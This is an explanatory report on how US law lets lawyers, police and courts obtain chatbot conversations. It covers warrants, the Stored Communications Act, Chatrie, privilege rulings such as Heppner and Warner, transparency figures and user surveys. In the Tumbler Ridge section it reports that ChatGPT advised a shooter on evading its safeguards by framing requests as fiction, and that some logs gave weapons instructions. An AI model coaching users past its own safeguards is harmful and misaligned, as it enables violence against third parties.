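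The salesman knew about subpoenas, since he asked about one, but he did not treat the chatbot's record of the conversation as something his opponent might read. His case shows that a person can know about discovery in general without applying that knowledge to the chat they are having, though one case can't show how common this is.

### Demanding the chats from the company

Police who can't get into a phone, or who don't want to alert its owner, can take a warrant to the chatbot company. Under the policy OpenAI put into effect in January 2026, the request must identify the account unambiguously and state the period it covers. European users' accounts belong to an Irish subsidiary, which requires an order from an Irish judge or, for most foreign police, a request through diplomatic channels.

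Federal law lets an agency ask a provider to preserve a copy of a user's chats before the agency gets a warrant, because the user may delete them in the meantime. OpenAI keeps the data for 90 days on such a request, and for another 90 if the agency asks again. A judge doesn't have to approve the request, but the agency still needs legal process to see the data. According to Google's *Requests for User Information FAQs*, a preservation request covers only data the company already holds, not conversations the user has later.

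OpenAI's policy is to tell users about a government demand before it discloses anything, so that they can contest it. It makes exceptions when the law forbids notice, when notice could endanger someone, and when notice would be counterproductive, such as when someone else has taken over the account. If a court's secrecy order expires, the company tells the user then. Anthropic and Google make similar promises.

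These are company policies, and users may have trouble enforcing them. Android Authority reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed complaints accusing Google of deceptive trade practices because it gave a student's data to US authorities without telling him first. Google answered that it informs users unless a legal order or an "exceptional circumstance" prevents it. Android Authority asked which of these had applied but had received no reply by the time it published. The complaints concerned a Google account, not chatbot logs in particular, but Gemini users rely on the same promise of notice.

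In an emergency, an agency can ask OpenAI for a user's data without any court process. It must explain what the danger is, why there is no time to get a warrant, and how the data would help. OpenAI's decision is the only check before disclosure, but it appears to be a real one, since the company received ten such requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. Companies also report some users to the police without being asked. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) found that none of six major US companies disclosed the specific factual thresholds it uses.

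Private litigants face more obstacles. OpenAI (2026) accepts civil subpoenas only if they come from one of two California courts or have been endorsed by a California court. It may not be able to find an account from just a name, phone number or IP address. If the account belongs to the other party in the case, OpenAI may refuse to produce any records until the lawyer has tried to get them from that person directly. It promises to notify users before disclosure where legally possible and appropriate. A subpoena to OpenAI would therefore be a slow second choice for the mother's lawyer, useful mainly if she believed the father had deleted chats or was lying about them.

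### Does the Stored Communications Act cover chatbots?

It is unclear whether that subpoena could get her the conversations. The answer depends on the Stored Communications Act, a law that Congress passed in 1986 to protect email and other data held by outside companies. The Act limits what these companies may disclose voluntarily and sets out what the government needs to compel disclosure.

The Act distinguishes content, which includes the chatbot's answers as well as the father's prompts, from account data such as his name and times of use. A government agency can obtain basic subscriber details with a subpoena, and the Act lets companies give account data to private parties. Content has much stronger protection. According to Cheon and colleagues' summary of the rules for private communications, law enforcement obtains content mainly by warrant. A provider may disclose it voluntarily only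 under listed exceptions, including when the user consents, when an emergency involves danger of death or serious injury, and when the provider inadvertently comes across contents that appear to concern a crime.

The Act's exceptions don't include subpoenas from private litigants, so courts have generally refused to make email and social media companies hand over their users' messages in civil cases. If the Act covers ChatGPT, the mother's lawyer has to get the conversations from the father. If it doesn't, OpenAI loses its strongest ground for refusing to provide them.

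Chatbots don't fit easily into the Act, which protects the customers of two kinds of service that Congress defined long before chatbots existed. An "electronic communication service", such as an email provider, lets people send and receive messages, but a chatbot company answers the user's messages with software it runs instead of delivering them to another person. A "remote computing service" stores or processes data for the public. This definition seems to fit better, since a chatbot processes text that a user submits, but the Act protects such data only if the provider isn't authorized to look at it for purposes other than storage and processing.

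AI companies do look at it for other purposes, since they train on consumer chats by default. A California appeals court held in 2024 that Snap and Meta had lost the Act's protection because they could use their customers' content for their own business. The case went to the state's supreme court, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) argued that a company's access for legitimate business purposes should not affect that protection. The case was still pending in July 2026. If the appeals court's view prevails and other courts apply it to chatbots, the father's opponents could get chats from his free account, which lets OpenAI train on them, more easily than chats from his office account, which doesn't.

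Some lawyers think the Act already covers chatbot logs. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026) argues that it requires a warrant for both prompts and responses, which would match OpenAI's and Anthropic's current practice. But companies can change their policies more easily than Congress can change a statute, and their practice doesn't settle what a court would require of them.

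Even when the Act clearly covers a service, its text lets the government obtain some stored content with a subpoena if the user receives notice. Large providers stopped accepting subpoenas for content after a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the Fourth Amendment protects email. For police demands, whether the Fourth Amendment protects chats may therefore matter more than whether the Act covers chatbots.

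### The third-party doctrine after *Chatrie*

For decades the Supreme Court held that people lose most of their Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to someone else. It applied this rule, called the third-party doctrine, to bank records in 1976 and to dialed telephone numbers in 1979. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* explains that the doctrine rests on the principle that nobody can reasonably expect privacy in what they freely share, and concludes that protection for chat histories may depend largely on the doctrine's limits. Taken literally, the doctrine would cover every chatbot conversation, because the user types it into a company's computer.

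The Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had obtained 127 days of records showing which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that this was a search, so the government generally needed a warrant. Phones report their location without the owner doing anything, and few people can live without one, so the justices didn't consider the information shared in the ordinary sense. They were also concerned about how much the records showed of a person's life. They called the decision narrow and did not overrule the older cases.

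The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), decided on June 29, went further. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) recounts that the case began in May 2019, when a robber took $195,000 from a Virginia credit union. The police had no suspect, so they got a geofence warrant, which required Google to provide information on phones that had been near the credit union around the time of the robbery. The data led them to Okello Chatrie.

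The government had two arguments that weren't available in *Carpenter*. The records covered only a few hours instead of months, and they came from Location History, an optional Google feature that Chatrie had switched on. The Court still held, by six votes to three, that the police had conducted a search. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026) quotes the Court's conclusion that the police intruded on a protected interest "even though for only a limited time, and from a third-party tech company". The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid and returned that question to the appeals court.

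Chat logs were not at issue, and lawyers disagree about how far the reasoning extends. Those who would extend it argue that a conversation reveals more than a location. A record that the father's phone was near a bar suggests that he may have been drinking, but he told the chatbot that he was drinking and how often. EFF adds that the law has long protected the content of letters and emails, and that a chatbot thread can be as intimate as a diary. It also predicts that without a warrant requirement, people would hold back from using chatbots to learn or seek help.

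The other side can argue that *Chatrie* concerns location, and that typing a message is more deliberate than carrying a phone. Pennsylvania's supreme court took a similar view in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), ruling that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches, according to Fallon. But *Kurtz* predates *Chatrie* and is now a weaker guide, because the defendant in *Chatrie* had also made a choice that led Google to store his data. The law firm Perkins Coie calls the status of chatbot conversations an open question.

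Judge Stein relied on the same idea of voluntary sharing in the New York Times case. *Chatrie*, decided six months later, makes that reasoning look weaker. But it doesn't overturn his ruling, because the Fourth Amendment restricts the government, and Stein was balancing interests in a suit between private companies. For the same reason, the amendment doesn't protect the father from the mother's lawyer.

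### From a prompt to an unknown user

Most warrants are for the chats of a known person, but investigators can also use one to find out who wrote a particular prompt. In autumn 2025 a court in Maine unsealed what Best Lawyers calls the first known federal warrant to OpenAI. Forbes reported in October 2025 that Homeland Security investigators were looking for the administrator of a child abuse site on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities. He had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and had shared some harmless prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting Q from *Star Trek*. The investigators asked OpenAI to identify the account used to write the prompts, although they reportedly identified their suspect from other things he had told the agent.

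That warrant targeted one person, whose exact words the investigators already had. A broader warrant would cover everyone who had entered a prompt on a certain subject. After a fatal poisoning, for example, the police might seek to identify all users in the area who had asked about that poison in the previous month. The results could include the killer, but also people with innocent reasons for asking, such as a nurse, a novelist or a parent whose child had eaten a berry.

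Police already run such reverse searches on search-engine records and phone locations. The law professor Paul Ohm expects the practice to spread to chatbots because they hold a "gold mine of evidence", according to Stanford CIS. He argues that the Stored Communications Act probably doesn't authorize reverse searches and that they likely violate the Fourth Amendment. *Chatrie* supports part of this argument because it treats a reverse search for location data as a Fourth Amendment search. But if judges may issue warrants that name no suspect, the decision would only require police to get a warrant first. The majority left that question open, though Justices Sotomayor and Jackson would have held the warrant unconstitutional, according to NACDL, the defense lawyers' association.

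OpenAI says it can't easily search its older conversations by their text, though the publishers in the Times case dispute this. OpenAI's policy also requires requests to include enough information to identify an account unambiguously. That would exclude a request for everyone who asked about a poison, but might allow one based on a long and distinctive prompt.

A reverse search would weaken one of the precautions described earlier. Even if the father left his name out of a chat and changed his children's ages, police would find his account with a warrant based on the subject of his question.

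### How often governments ask

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026, nearly twice as many as in the preceding six months. The table also shows OpenAI's earlier figures, including those for its first comparable period, and figures from the newest report Anthropic had listed by late July 2026.

| | Content requests | Account-data requests | Emergency requests |
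|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI for content rose elevenfold in a year and a half, while the number of users grew much more slowly. In those six months, OpenAI still received only about one content request for every 8 million users, based on the 1.2 billion weekly users it reported in September 2026. A request can cover several accounts, but those that led OpenAI to disclose content in late 2025 covered fewer than one and a half on average, so counting accounts instead of requests wouldn't change the rate much.

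Anthropic received two requests for content, covering eight accounts, and provided data in response to both. It received 20 requests for account information and provided data for seven of them. It also received seven preservation requests covering 29 accounts, which may overlap with the accounts in the other requests. By comparison, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts for breaking its rules in the first half of 2026.

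Google receives far more requests. Its *Global requests for user information* lists 236,520 requests covering 510,794 accounts in the first half of 2024, and Google disclosed some information in response to 82% of the requests. These totals combine all of Google's services, including Gmail and YouTube, so they don't show how many requests concern Gemini, which passed a billion monthly users in 2026. Reverse searches select accounts by other criteria instead of naming them, and Google doesn't always count those accounts, so the totals also leave out some of the people affected.

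As police get used to asking for chatbot data, requests could rise the way they did at Google. Google received 12,539 requests in the second half of 2009, about a nineteenth of the 2024 figure. The Star's *US government requests for social media user data are soaring* (2026) reports a calculation by the privacy company Proton that US government requests to Google, Apple and Meta rose by 770% in a decade, whichever party was in power. Proton sells services that compete with Google's on privacy, but it took its numbers from the companies' own reports. The early growth rate at OpenAI is a poor guide to later years because it starts from such a small base.

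The companies report US national security demands separately and only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249. The totals also omit civil demands and chats taken directly from users, so they would not include Schaefer, R.K.C. or the Michigan salesman.

For most users, the chance that a government will ask a company for their chats is therefore very small. The father, however, is already in a lawsuit about his fitness as a parent. His opponent has a reason to ask for his chats, and she can do so without a warrant or OpenAI's help, so the rate of government requests across a billion users is almost no use for estimating his risk.

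### When the company is the defendant

A person's chats can also be disclosed when someone sues the company that made the chatbot. In the New York Times case this happened in bulk, and OpenAI complained in its December 2025 brief that the users had "no opportunity to object". When a suit is about what a chatbot told a particular person, that person's log is central to the case.

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without alerting the police, and she had opened another. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for negligence in a federal court in California. The chat logs became part of the court record, and the defendants asked the judge to keep them secret.

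Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley largely refused to seal the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats on December 3, 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). American courts presume that the public may see records central to a case, so a party seeking secrecy needs specific and compelling reasons. Corley found that OpenAI had no such reasons for a "blanket" seal. Many of the conversations were already public through press reports. The magazine *Mother Jones* had published two articles that autumn, one of which reported that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on how to get around its safeguards by presenting her scenarios as fiction.

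OpenAI had cited three legal grounds for sealing the logs. The first was the police investigation in Canada, but the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had not asked for the logs to stay sealed. The second was British Columbia's privacy law, but Corley dismissed OpenAI's citation of it as a "vague reference". The province opposed sealing, and nobody there had asserted a privacy interest in the month or more that the sealing request had been pending. The third was the Stored Communications Act, but Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

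The court found only that OpenAI had not met its burden of proving that the Act applies. It did not rule that the Act doesn't apply, so another judge could reach a different result on a fuller argument. Until one does, lawyers who want chat logs will cite the decision, and OpenAI will have a harder time using the Act to block their subpoenas.

The victims' side also asked the court to withhold passages that gave tactical advice or instructions for making explosives and other weapons, and Corley agreed. She gave the parties 14 days to discuss a narrow proposal for keeping those conversations sealed, and ordered the rest released on December 8. She refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. A central issue in the case was how ChatGPT responded to the shooter, who had told it she was a minor with mental health problems and had allegedly asked it for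 violent sexual fantasies.

The arguments for disclosure were unusually strong in this case. The user was dead, much of the material was already public, and the logs might show whether a company could have prevented a massacre. The only party arguing for privacy was the one the logs could embarrass. A living user with an ordinary secret would have a better claim, but would first have to learn of the dispute and then persuade the judge to hear the claim. The outsider who tried to join the Times case failed at the second step.

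## Why are chatbot conversations not legally privileged?

If the father in the custody case tells his lawyer that he drinks most nights, his opponent can't obtain that conversation. She can still have him questioned under oath about his drinking, because privilege protects what he told his lawyer, not the fact that he drinks. If he tells ChatGPT instead, a court may well treat the log as ordinary evidence. In 2026 several judges disagreed about whether either of two existing protections covers such a log.

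### The two protections

Attorney-client privilege covers only communications between a client and a lawyer that both keep confidential and that are made to obtain or provide legal advice. Roth and Wexler (2026), in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, explain that the privilege encourages clients to speak frankly so that their lawyers can advise them well. Courts read it narrowly because it keeps relevant evidence out of a case, and whoever claims it must prove that it applies.

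The second protection, for work product, covers material that someone prepares because of a lawsuit or the prospect of one. In federal civil cases, Rule 26(b)(3) protects documents prepared "by or for" a party or the party's representative.

| | Attorney-client privilege | Work product |
|---|---|---|
| Does it require a lawyer? | Yes, though a helper such as an interpreter may take part | Not under the text of the civil rule, but some courts require one |
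| What kind of sharing forfeits it? | Voluntary disclosure to most outsiders | Disclosure to an opponent, or in a way likely to reach one |
| Can an opponent's need override it? | Generally no, but it doesn't cover communications that further a crime or fraud | Yes, if the need is substantial and there is no reasonable substitute; a lawyer's own analysis has much stronger protection |

### *United States v. Heppner*

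Federal prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner of defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. In 2025, after he had received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was a target, he used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defense. His lawyers had not suggested this, but he typed in some of what they had told him and later shared the results with them. FBI agents seized 31 of these documents when they searched his home that November, and prosecutors agreed not to read them until a judge had ruled.

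On February 10, 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled for the government in *United States v. Heppner*. In his opinion, published a week later, he found that the documents lacked "at least two, if not all three" elements of attorney-client privilege.

On the first element, he held that Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim.

On the second, he held that the conversations were not confidential, relying on Anthropic's privacy policy. In the February 2025 version he cited, Anthropic told users that it collected their prompts and Claude's answers and used them for training. Anthropic also reserved the right to disclose data to third parties, including government regulators, and to do so in connection with a legal dispute even without a subpoena. Rakoff concluded that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality. He also quoted Judge Stein's ruling in the New York Times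 case, issued six weeks earlier, that users had voluntarily disclosed their conversations to OpenAI.

The opinion does not mention which Claude plan Heppner used or whether he had allowed training. Anthropic began training on consumer chats by default only in September 2025, so it may never have trained on Heppner's. A column on Justia Verdict criticizes Rakoff for not examining these details and warns that later courts are more likely to cite this broad reasoning than the uncontroversial parts of the decision.

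Rakoff considered the third element a closer call. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them. But because they had not directed him to do so, Rakoff asked only whether he had sought legal advice from Claude itself. He noted that when prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it answered that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one. That answer is weak evidence about the 31 documents, which his lawyers said outlined a defense strategy.

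Heppner later gave the documents to his lawyers, but sending an unprivileged document to a lawyer does not make it privileged. Rakoff added in a footnote that if any of the information Heppner typed in had been privileged, he had waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. Roth and Wexler read the ruling as leaving Heppner's original conversations with his lawyers protected, but that reading is hard to reconcile with the footnote. A client who pastes a lawyer's email into a chatbot may lose privilege over the email itself.

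Rakoff also rejected the work-product claim. Even if Heppner had prepared the documents because he expected to be charged, they weren't protected, because his lawyers hadn't written or requested them and the documents didn't reveal the lawyers' strategy.

This part of the decision is more contested. Roth and Wexler point out that the federal rules protect material a party creates without a lawyer, and that the criminal rule expressly mentions documents "made by the defendant". Rakoff answered that the criminal rule limits what a defendant must hand over in discovery, whereas the FBI had seized these documents under a warrant. His view has some support, since another federal appeals court held in 1981 that material prepared by a client never qualifies as work product.

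### Why Sohyon Warner kept her protection

On the day that Rakoff ruled from the bench, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti (2026) sided with a ChatGPT user in a Michigan case, *Warner v. Gilbarco*. Sohyon Warner, who had no lawyer, was suing Gilbarco and related companies for employment discrimination, and the companies demanded everything concerning her use of AI tools in the case. Patti denied the request. The companies had filed their motion 18 days after discovery closed, which was reason enough to deny most of it, but he also held that the material was irrelevant or nearly so, and that Rule 26(b)(3) protected it in any case.

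The companies argued that Warner had given up work-product protection by using ChatGPT. Patti replied that a person forfeits it only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one. He added that AI programs are "tools, not persons", even if they have administrators in the background.

Patti did not decide whether attorney-client privilege applied, according to McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026), so his order does not establish that ChatGPT conversations are privileged. The two judges disagree about what a chatbot is, but other differences between the cases explain more of the result. Warner represented herself, while Heppner had lawyers and acted without them. Her case also fell under the civil work-product rule, which expressly covers material prepared by a party. Sharing information with an AI company damages a claim of attorney-client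 privilege much more than a work-product claim.

Whether the father's messages are protected depends largely on why he wrote them. If he represents himself and asks ChatGPT to help him prepare for questions about his drinking, he can make Warner's argument. If he has a lawyer but does this on his own initiative, the mother's lawyer can cite *Heppner*. A message he wrote because he felt ashamed is not work product under either decision. Custody cases usually go to state courts, which have their own rules and don't have to follow either decision.

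### The rulings since then

In March, a third federal judge sided with Warner. Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell held in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026) that work-product protection can cover a self-represented person's AI material. Archie Morgan, who was suing his former employer without a lawyer, had refused to name the AI tool he was using. Braswell acknowledged that AI companies collect user data for training, but did not think this ended all expectation of privacy, any more than having a Gmail account does. She thought the case for privacy may even be stronger for chatbots than for email, because they "simulate empathy, foster trust" and invite people to disclose sensitive things. She still ordered Morgan to name his tool, because he hadn't shown that the name would reveal his strategy. Since the employer had asked only for the name, Roth and Wexler consider her broader discussion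 arguably unnecessary to the decision, which would make it less authoritative.

A self-represented defendant, Mr. Recchio, also protected logs held by OpenAI. Alpha Tech Lending had subpoenaed OpenAI for his prompts, his uploads and the answers he received, saying it wanted to examine the basis and accuracy of his claims. According to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*, Recchio called this a "fishing expedition", and on June 4 Justice Fischer agreed that the work-product rule applied.

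A challenge to a criminal warrant failed the same month. Lawyers for a defendant named Kim told a New York federal court that his ChatGPT records would reveal his communications with them, and Judge Schofield ordered OpenAI not to respond to the warrant while she considered the objection, as Inner City Press (2026) reported. She rejected it a week later. According to Roth and Wexler, privilege doesn't prevent the police from seizing material under a valid warrant, but it can limit what they may read afterwards. For example, a court may appoint someone outside the investigation to screen the files.

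In October, a federal court in Florida took a middle position in *Fontainebleau Florida Hotel v. Boteach*. It held that AI material can be work product even if no lawyer directed its preparation, contrary to Rakoff's view. But the court refused to protect the defendant's AI conversations as a group, and required evidence that each document was prepared because of litigation. Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) lists this decision with *Heppner*, *Warner* and *Morgan*. All four come from trial courts, which aren't bound by one another's rulings, and the tracker lists no appellate decision.

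### If a lawyer directs the chat

Rakoff left open whether the privilege could have applied if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude. In that case, he wrote, Claude might arguably have functioned like a highly trained professional acting as a lawyer's agent. He was referring to *United States v. Kovel* (1961), in which a federal appeals court extended the privilege to an accountant who helped a lawyer understand a client's affairs.

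A lawyer can't rely on this by relabeling a client's research afterwards. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* advises that the lawyer's direction must be genuine, documented and meaningful. The National Law Review described it as unresolved whether chats are protected even when a represented client uses a business AI service on a lawyer's instructions, and the four rulings in Crowell & Moring's tracker don't settle the question.

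Business terms can weaken Rakoff's argument about confidentiality, but they may not be enough on their own to make a conversation privileged, because an employee who asks a chatbot a question still isn't asking a lawyer. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) concludes that his reasoning applies to some business services that nonlawyers use to ask legal questions, and suggests setting up those services as agents of the company's lawyers.

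Prompts written for a lawsuit can also become evidence because of how a party uses the results. *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (Minerva26, 2026) reports that a federal judge held that an expert witness's side must disclose the prompts her team used to choose which documents she reviewed, because her opinions were based partly on them. The team had not kept a complete record of the prompts.

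### Did Rakoff get it right?

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, think Rakoff reached the right result but should have stopped after finding that Claude was not a lawyer and that Heppner had acted on his own. They object to his use of Anthropic's privacy policy because lawyers routinely store privileged documents with cloud companies without forfeiting the privilege, provided they take reasonable steps to keep the documents confidential. Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 have similar terms, so the same reasoning could expose a letter that a client drafts in an online word processor. They also cite a 2024 decision by the appeals court above Rakoff's, which held that Google's terms of service did not end a user's reasonable expectation that his emails would be private from the government.

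They are also concerned about cost. A client who doesn't speak English can preserve privilege by hiring a legal interpreter at $50 to $150 an hour, but might lose it by using an AI translator.

Elizabeth Guo went further on the Harvard Law Review's blog. As Roth and Wexler summarize her argument, a client who confidentially uses a chatbot to prepare to talk to a lawyer is using a tool, much like a notepad, and courts have protected clients' notes in Google Docs without considering whether Google is a lawyer.

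The main defense of the decision is that a chatbot is not comparable to a notepad. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* argues that a chatbot is something a person converses with. McDermott's *Using AI without waiving privilege* similarly treats the ruling as an application of settled rules about disclosure to outsiders, with the chatbot as the outsider. Roth and Wexler criticize Rakoff but concede that a chatbot does more than hold a client's own thoughts, because people use it to gain expertise they lack.

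Roth and Wexler would apply *Kovel* instead, asking whether the conversation was "necessary, or at least highly useful" for getting help from a lawyer. The client may choose the helper, as when someone brings an interpreter to the lawyer's office. Some courts apply a stricter standard, requiring the helper to be nearly indispensable. Many casual chats would fail either test, and Roth and Wexler accept that Heppner's might have failed too.

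The defense of *Heppner* is convincing on the narrow point that chatting with Claude is different from writing on a notepad. It justifies the confidentiality finding less well, because email companies are also third parties with a right to disclose data, yet courts don't treat every email to a lawyer as public. *Chatrie*, decided four months after *Heppner*, weakens that finding further, although it concerned police searches, not privilege.

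### Doctors, therapists and Altman's proposal

The privileges for doctors and therapists don't cover chatbots for much the same reason. Rakoff adopted the legal scholar Ira Robbins's view that all recognized privileges require "a trusting human relationship". For lawyers, this is a relationship with a licensed professional who owes the client special duties and can be disciplined for breaking them. A chatbot may respond to an account of panic attacks much as a therapist would, but it has no license. The law protects a client who reasonably mistakes an impostor for a lawyer, but a person who knows they are talking to software would struggle to claim a similar mistake. Since *Heppner* involved only lawyers, Rakoff's remark about other privileges is not a binding ruling on them.

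On June 5, 2025, about three weeks after the preservation order, OpenAI's Sam Altman posted on X that the company had been thinking about the need for "something like 'AI privilege'". He thinks talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. OpenAI was then trying to overturn the order, and such a privilege could also give the company a new ground for resisting demands for its logs. Roth and Wexler note that federal judges can recognize a new privilege without legislation.

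### Would refusing training change the result?

If a company's right to train on chats weakens their confidentiality, a careful user has a reason to switch training off. Rakoff did not give this advice, but some lawyers give it to other lawyers. The Florida Bar Business Law Section's *Before You Prompt* recommends business tools whose contracts bar training and allow deletion. Ordinary users may draw the same lesson, but that is an inference, and the lawyers' advice does not show how many have.

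Turning off training would probably not have saved Heppner's privilege claim. Claude would still not have been a lawyer, and his own lawyers would still not have asked him to use it. Anthropic would also have kept its right to disclose his chats, which was part of Rakoff's reasoning on confidentiality. The court let Warner keep her protection without asking about her training settings.

The training setting could matter in a case between these two. If the father's lawyer told him to use a chatbot to put together a timeline of his drinking and the children's visits, that instruction might satisfy the other two elements, leaving confidentiality as the main dispute. Roth and Wexler argue that a company's use of prompts for training should not necessarily destroy the privilege, because the test is whether the client took reasonable steps to keep the communication secret. Refusing training would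 be one such step and would be easy to prove. A judge who followed Rakoff could still rule against the father because the company may disclose his chats, so a business contract that limits both training and disclosure would protect him better than the setting on his free account.

Courts have gone further where a chat contains an opponent's secrets. Dominguez Braswell held that training did not forfeit Morgan's own protection, but she barred both sides from entering confidential case material into an AI tool unless a contract forbids the provider to train on it or disclose it to outsiders, with a narrow exception for running the service. She acknowledged that this would rule out most, if not all, free and cheap tools and put people without lawyers at a disadvantage. According to *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (Smith, 2026), the court in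 that case barred "open-loop" AI tools for all discovery material and required secure "closed-loop" ones.

Keeping confidential files on one's own computer may not prevent a protective order violation if an AI agent can access them. In December 2026, a federal judge in Kansas ruled that Alan Tillman, whom Airbnb was suing over a trademark, had violated a protective order by giving an AI agent linked to his ChatGPT account access to Airbnb's confidential files. Tillman argued that he had never uploaded anything because the files stayed on his own drive (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). He had not certified in writing the safeguards that the order required before giving the agent access.

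Under orders like Morgan's, confidential material can't be used for training, whatever the user prefers. An ordinary ChatGPT user who opts out of training must also remember not to rate the answers, since a rating bypasses the opt-out. A user who follows the lawyers' advice consistently would therefore withhold feedback as well as chats.

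## Do users know that their chats can be disclosed?

The law can make users more guarded only if they think their chats could be disclosed, and they may underestimate or overestimate that risk. In recent US studies, researchers have asked chatbot users many questions about privacy but have rarely asked whether they knew that a lawyer or the police could obtain their chats.

### Worry about privacy in general

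*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 US adults who used ChatGPT at least monthly. The study's plan was registered in April 2025, a month before the preservation order. Most respondents (82%) rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents considered chats more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than text messages and phone calls. Yet 47% said they had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% personal finances, 27% their mental health and 13% legal questions.

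Only 18% of respondents didn't find chats sensitive, so even if all of them discussed health, at least 29% of the whole sample rated chats as sensitive and discussed health anyway. The minimum is 17% for finances and zero for legal questions. The figures don't measure how much each person revealed. Someone who asked about a headache and someone who described an addiction would both count as having discussed health.

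On a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement), respondents averaged 40 on the statement that their chats would stay private and 64 on the statement that they had privacy concerns about ChatGPT. So they leaned toward expecting some kind of exposure, but the survey had no question about subpoenas, and they may have been thinking of hackers or advertisers.

In a part of the survey more relevant to legal exposure, each respondent read 30 short scenarios in which someone had received their ChatGPT conversations, and rated how appropriate and how concerning each was. The researchers randomly varied seven details, including the recipient, the purpose and whether the user had consented. Scenarios in which a government agency received the conversations scored only 0.2 points lower on appropriateness than those with a hospital, and scenarios in which the purpose was fighting terrorism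 scored 1.4 points lower than those in which it was improving the user's experience with AI. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Collecting the data without telling the user lowered the score by 4.2 points compared with asking for consent first, and leaving in identifying information lowered it by 2.0.

Respondents therefore seemed to care more about how their chats were shared than about who received them. They might be less calm about a subpoena, because in the scenarios the agency never forced the company to hand over the chats or investigated the user.

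*From Awareness to Practice*, presented by Gumusel, Yan and Otenen in February 2026, reports a survey of 267 US chatbot users about privacy policies. Respondents were recruited over four months through social media and personal contacts, and the sample was young and highly educated. On a five-point scale, respondents averaged 2.38 for reviewing a chatbot's privacy policy or terms, 2.30 for feeling well informed about its data practices, and 1.98 for confidence that it handles personal data securely and responsibly. 95% said they would hesitate to share credit card numbers, and 70% said the same of medical information.

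The respondents clearly distrusted chatbots with their data, but the questions were about companies' data practices. A person can distrust a company without knowing that an opponent in a lawsuit can ask for the same data.

### What users say in interviews

Interviews give a better idea of which dangers people have in mind, although the samples are too small to support estimates for all users.

In August and September 2024, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support (*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, 2025). They left "privacy" out of their recruitment materials to avoid attracting people who were unusually worried about it. Seven participants believed that HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, or similar rules protected their conversations. One had always signed confidentiality papers with her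 therapists and assumed that ChatGPT's terms contained something similar. But HIPAA applies to certain healthcare providers and their business partners, and most chatbot services are neither.

Thirteen of the 21 people worried that employers, insurers or other outsiders would get their chats, and five worried about hackers. Ten took precautions. One woman, for example, asked the chatbot to treat her problems as those of a 65-year-old character in a book. The other eleven took none, some because they trusted the company and five because they thought precautions were pointless. People can therefore be equally open with a chatbot even if they have opposite beliefs about what will happen to their chats.

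In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) used interviews and focus groups to study 18 US adults who used chatbots for emotional support. Eight of them also kept diaries for four weeks. Participants often told a chatbot things they would not tell another person, because the conversation felt private and free of judgment. One said this "definitely reduces a barrier for me being candid". Those who knew more about companies' data practices were not reliably more worried or more careful. The researchers, not the participants, pointed out that lawyers can subpoena such chats.

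The authorities were a much more prominent worry in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026). Its 18 interviewees were US users, all assigned female at birth and aged 18 to 45, who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Half lived in states that ban abortion. Six recognized that the government could subpoena their conversations, eight thought companies might share data with the government or law enforcement, and nine worried about government surveillance.

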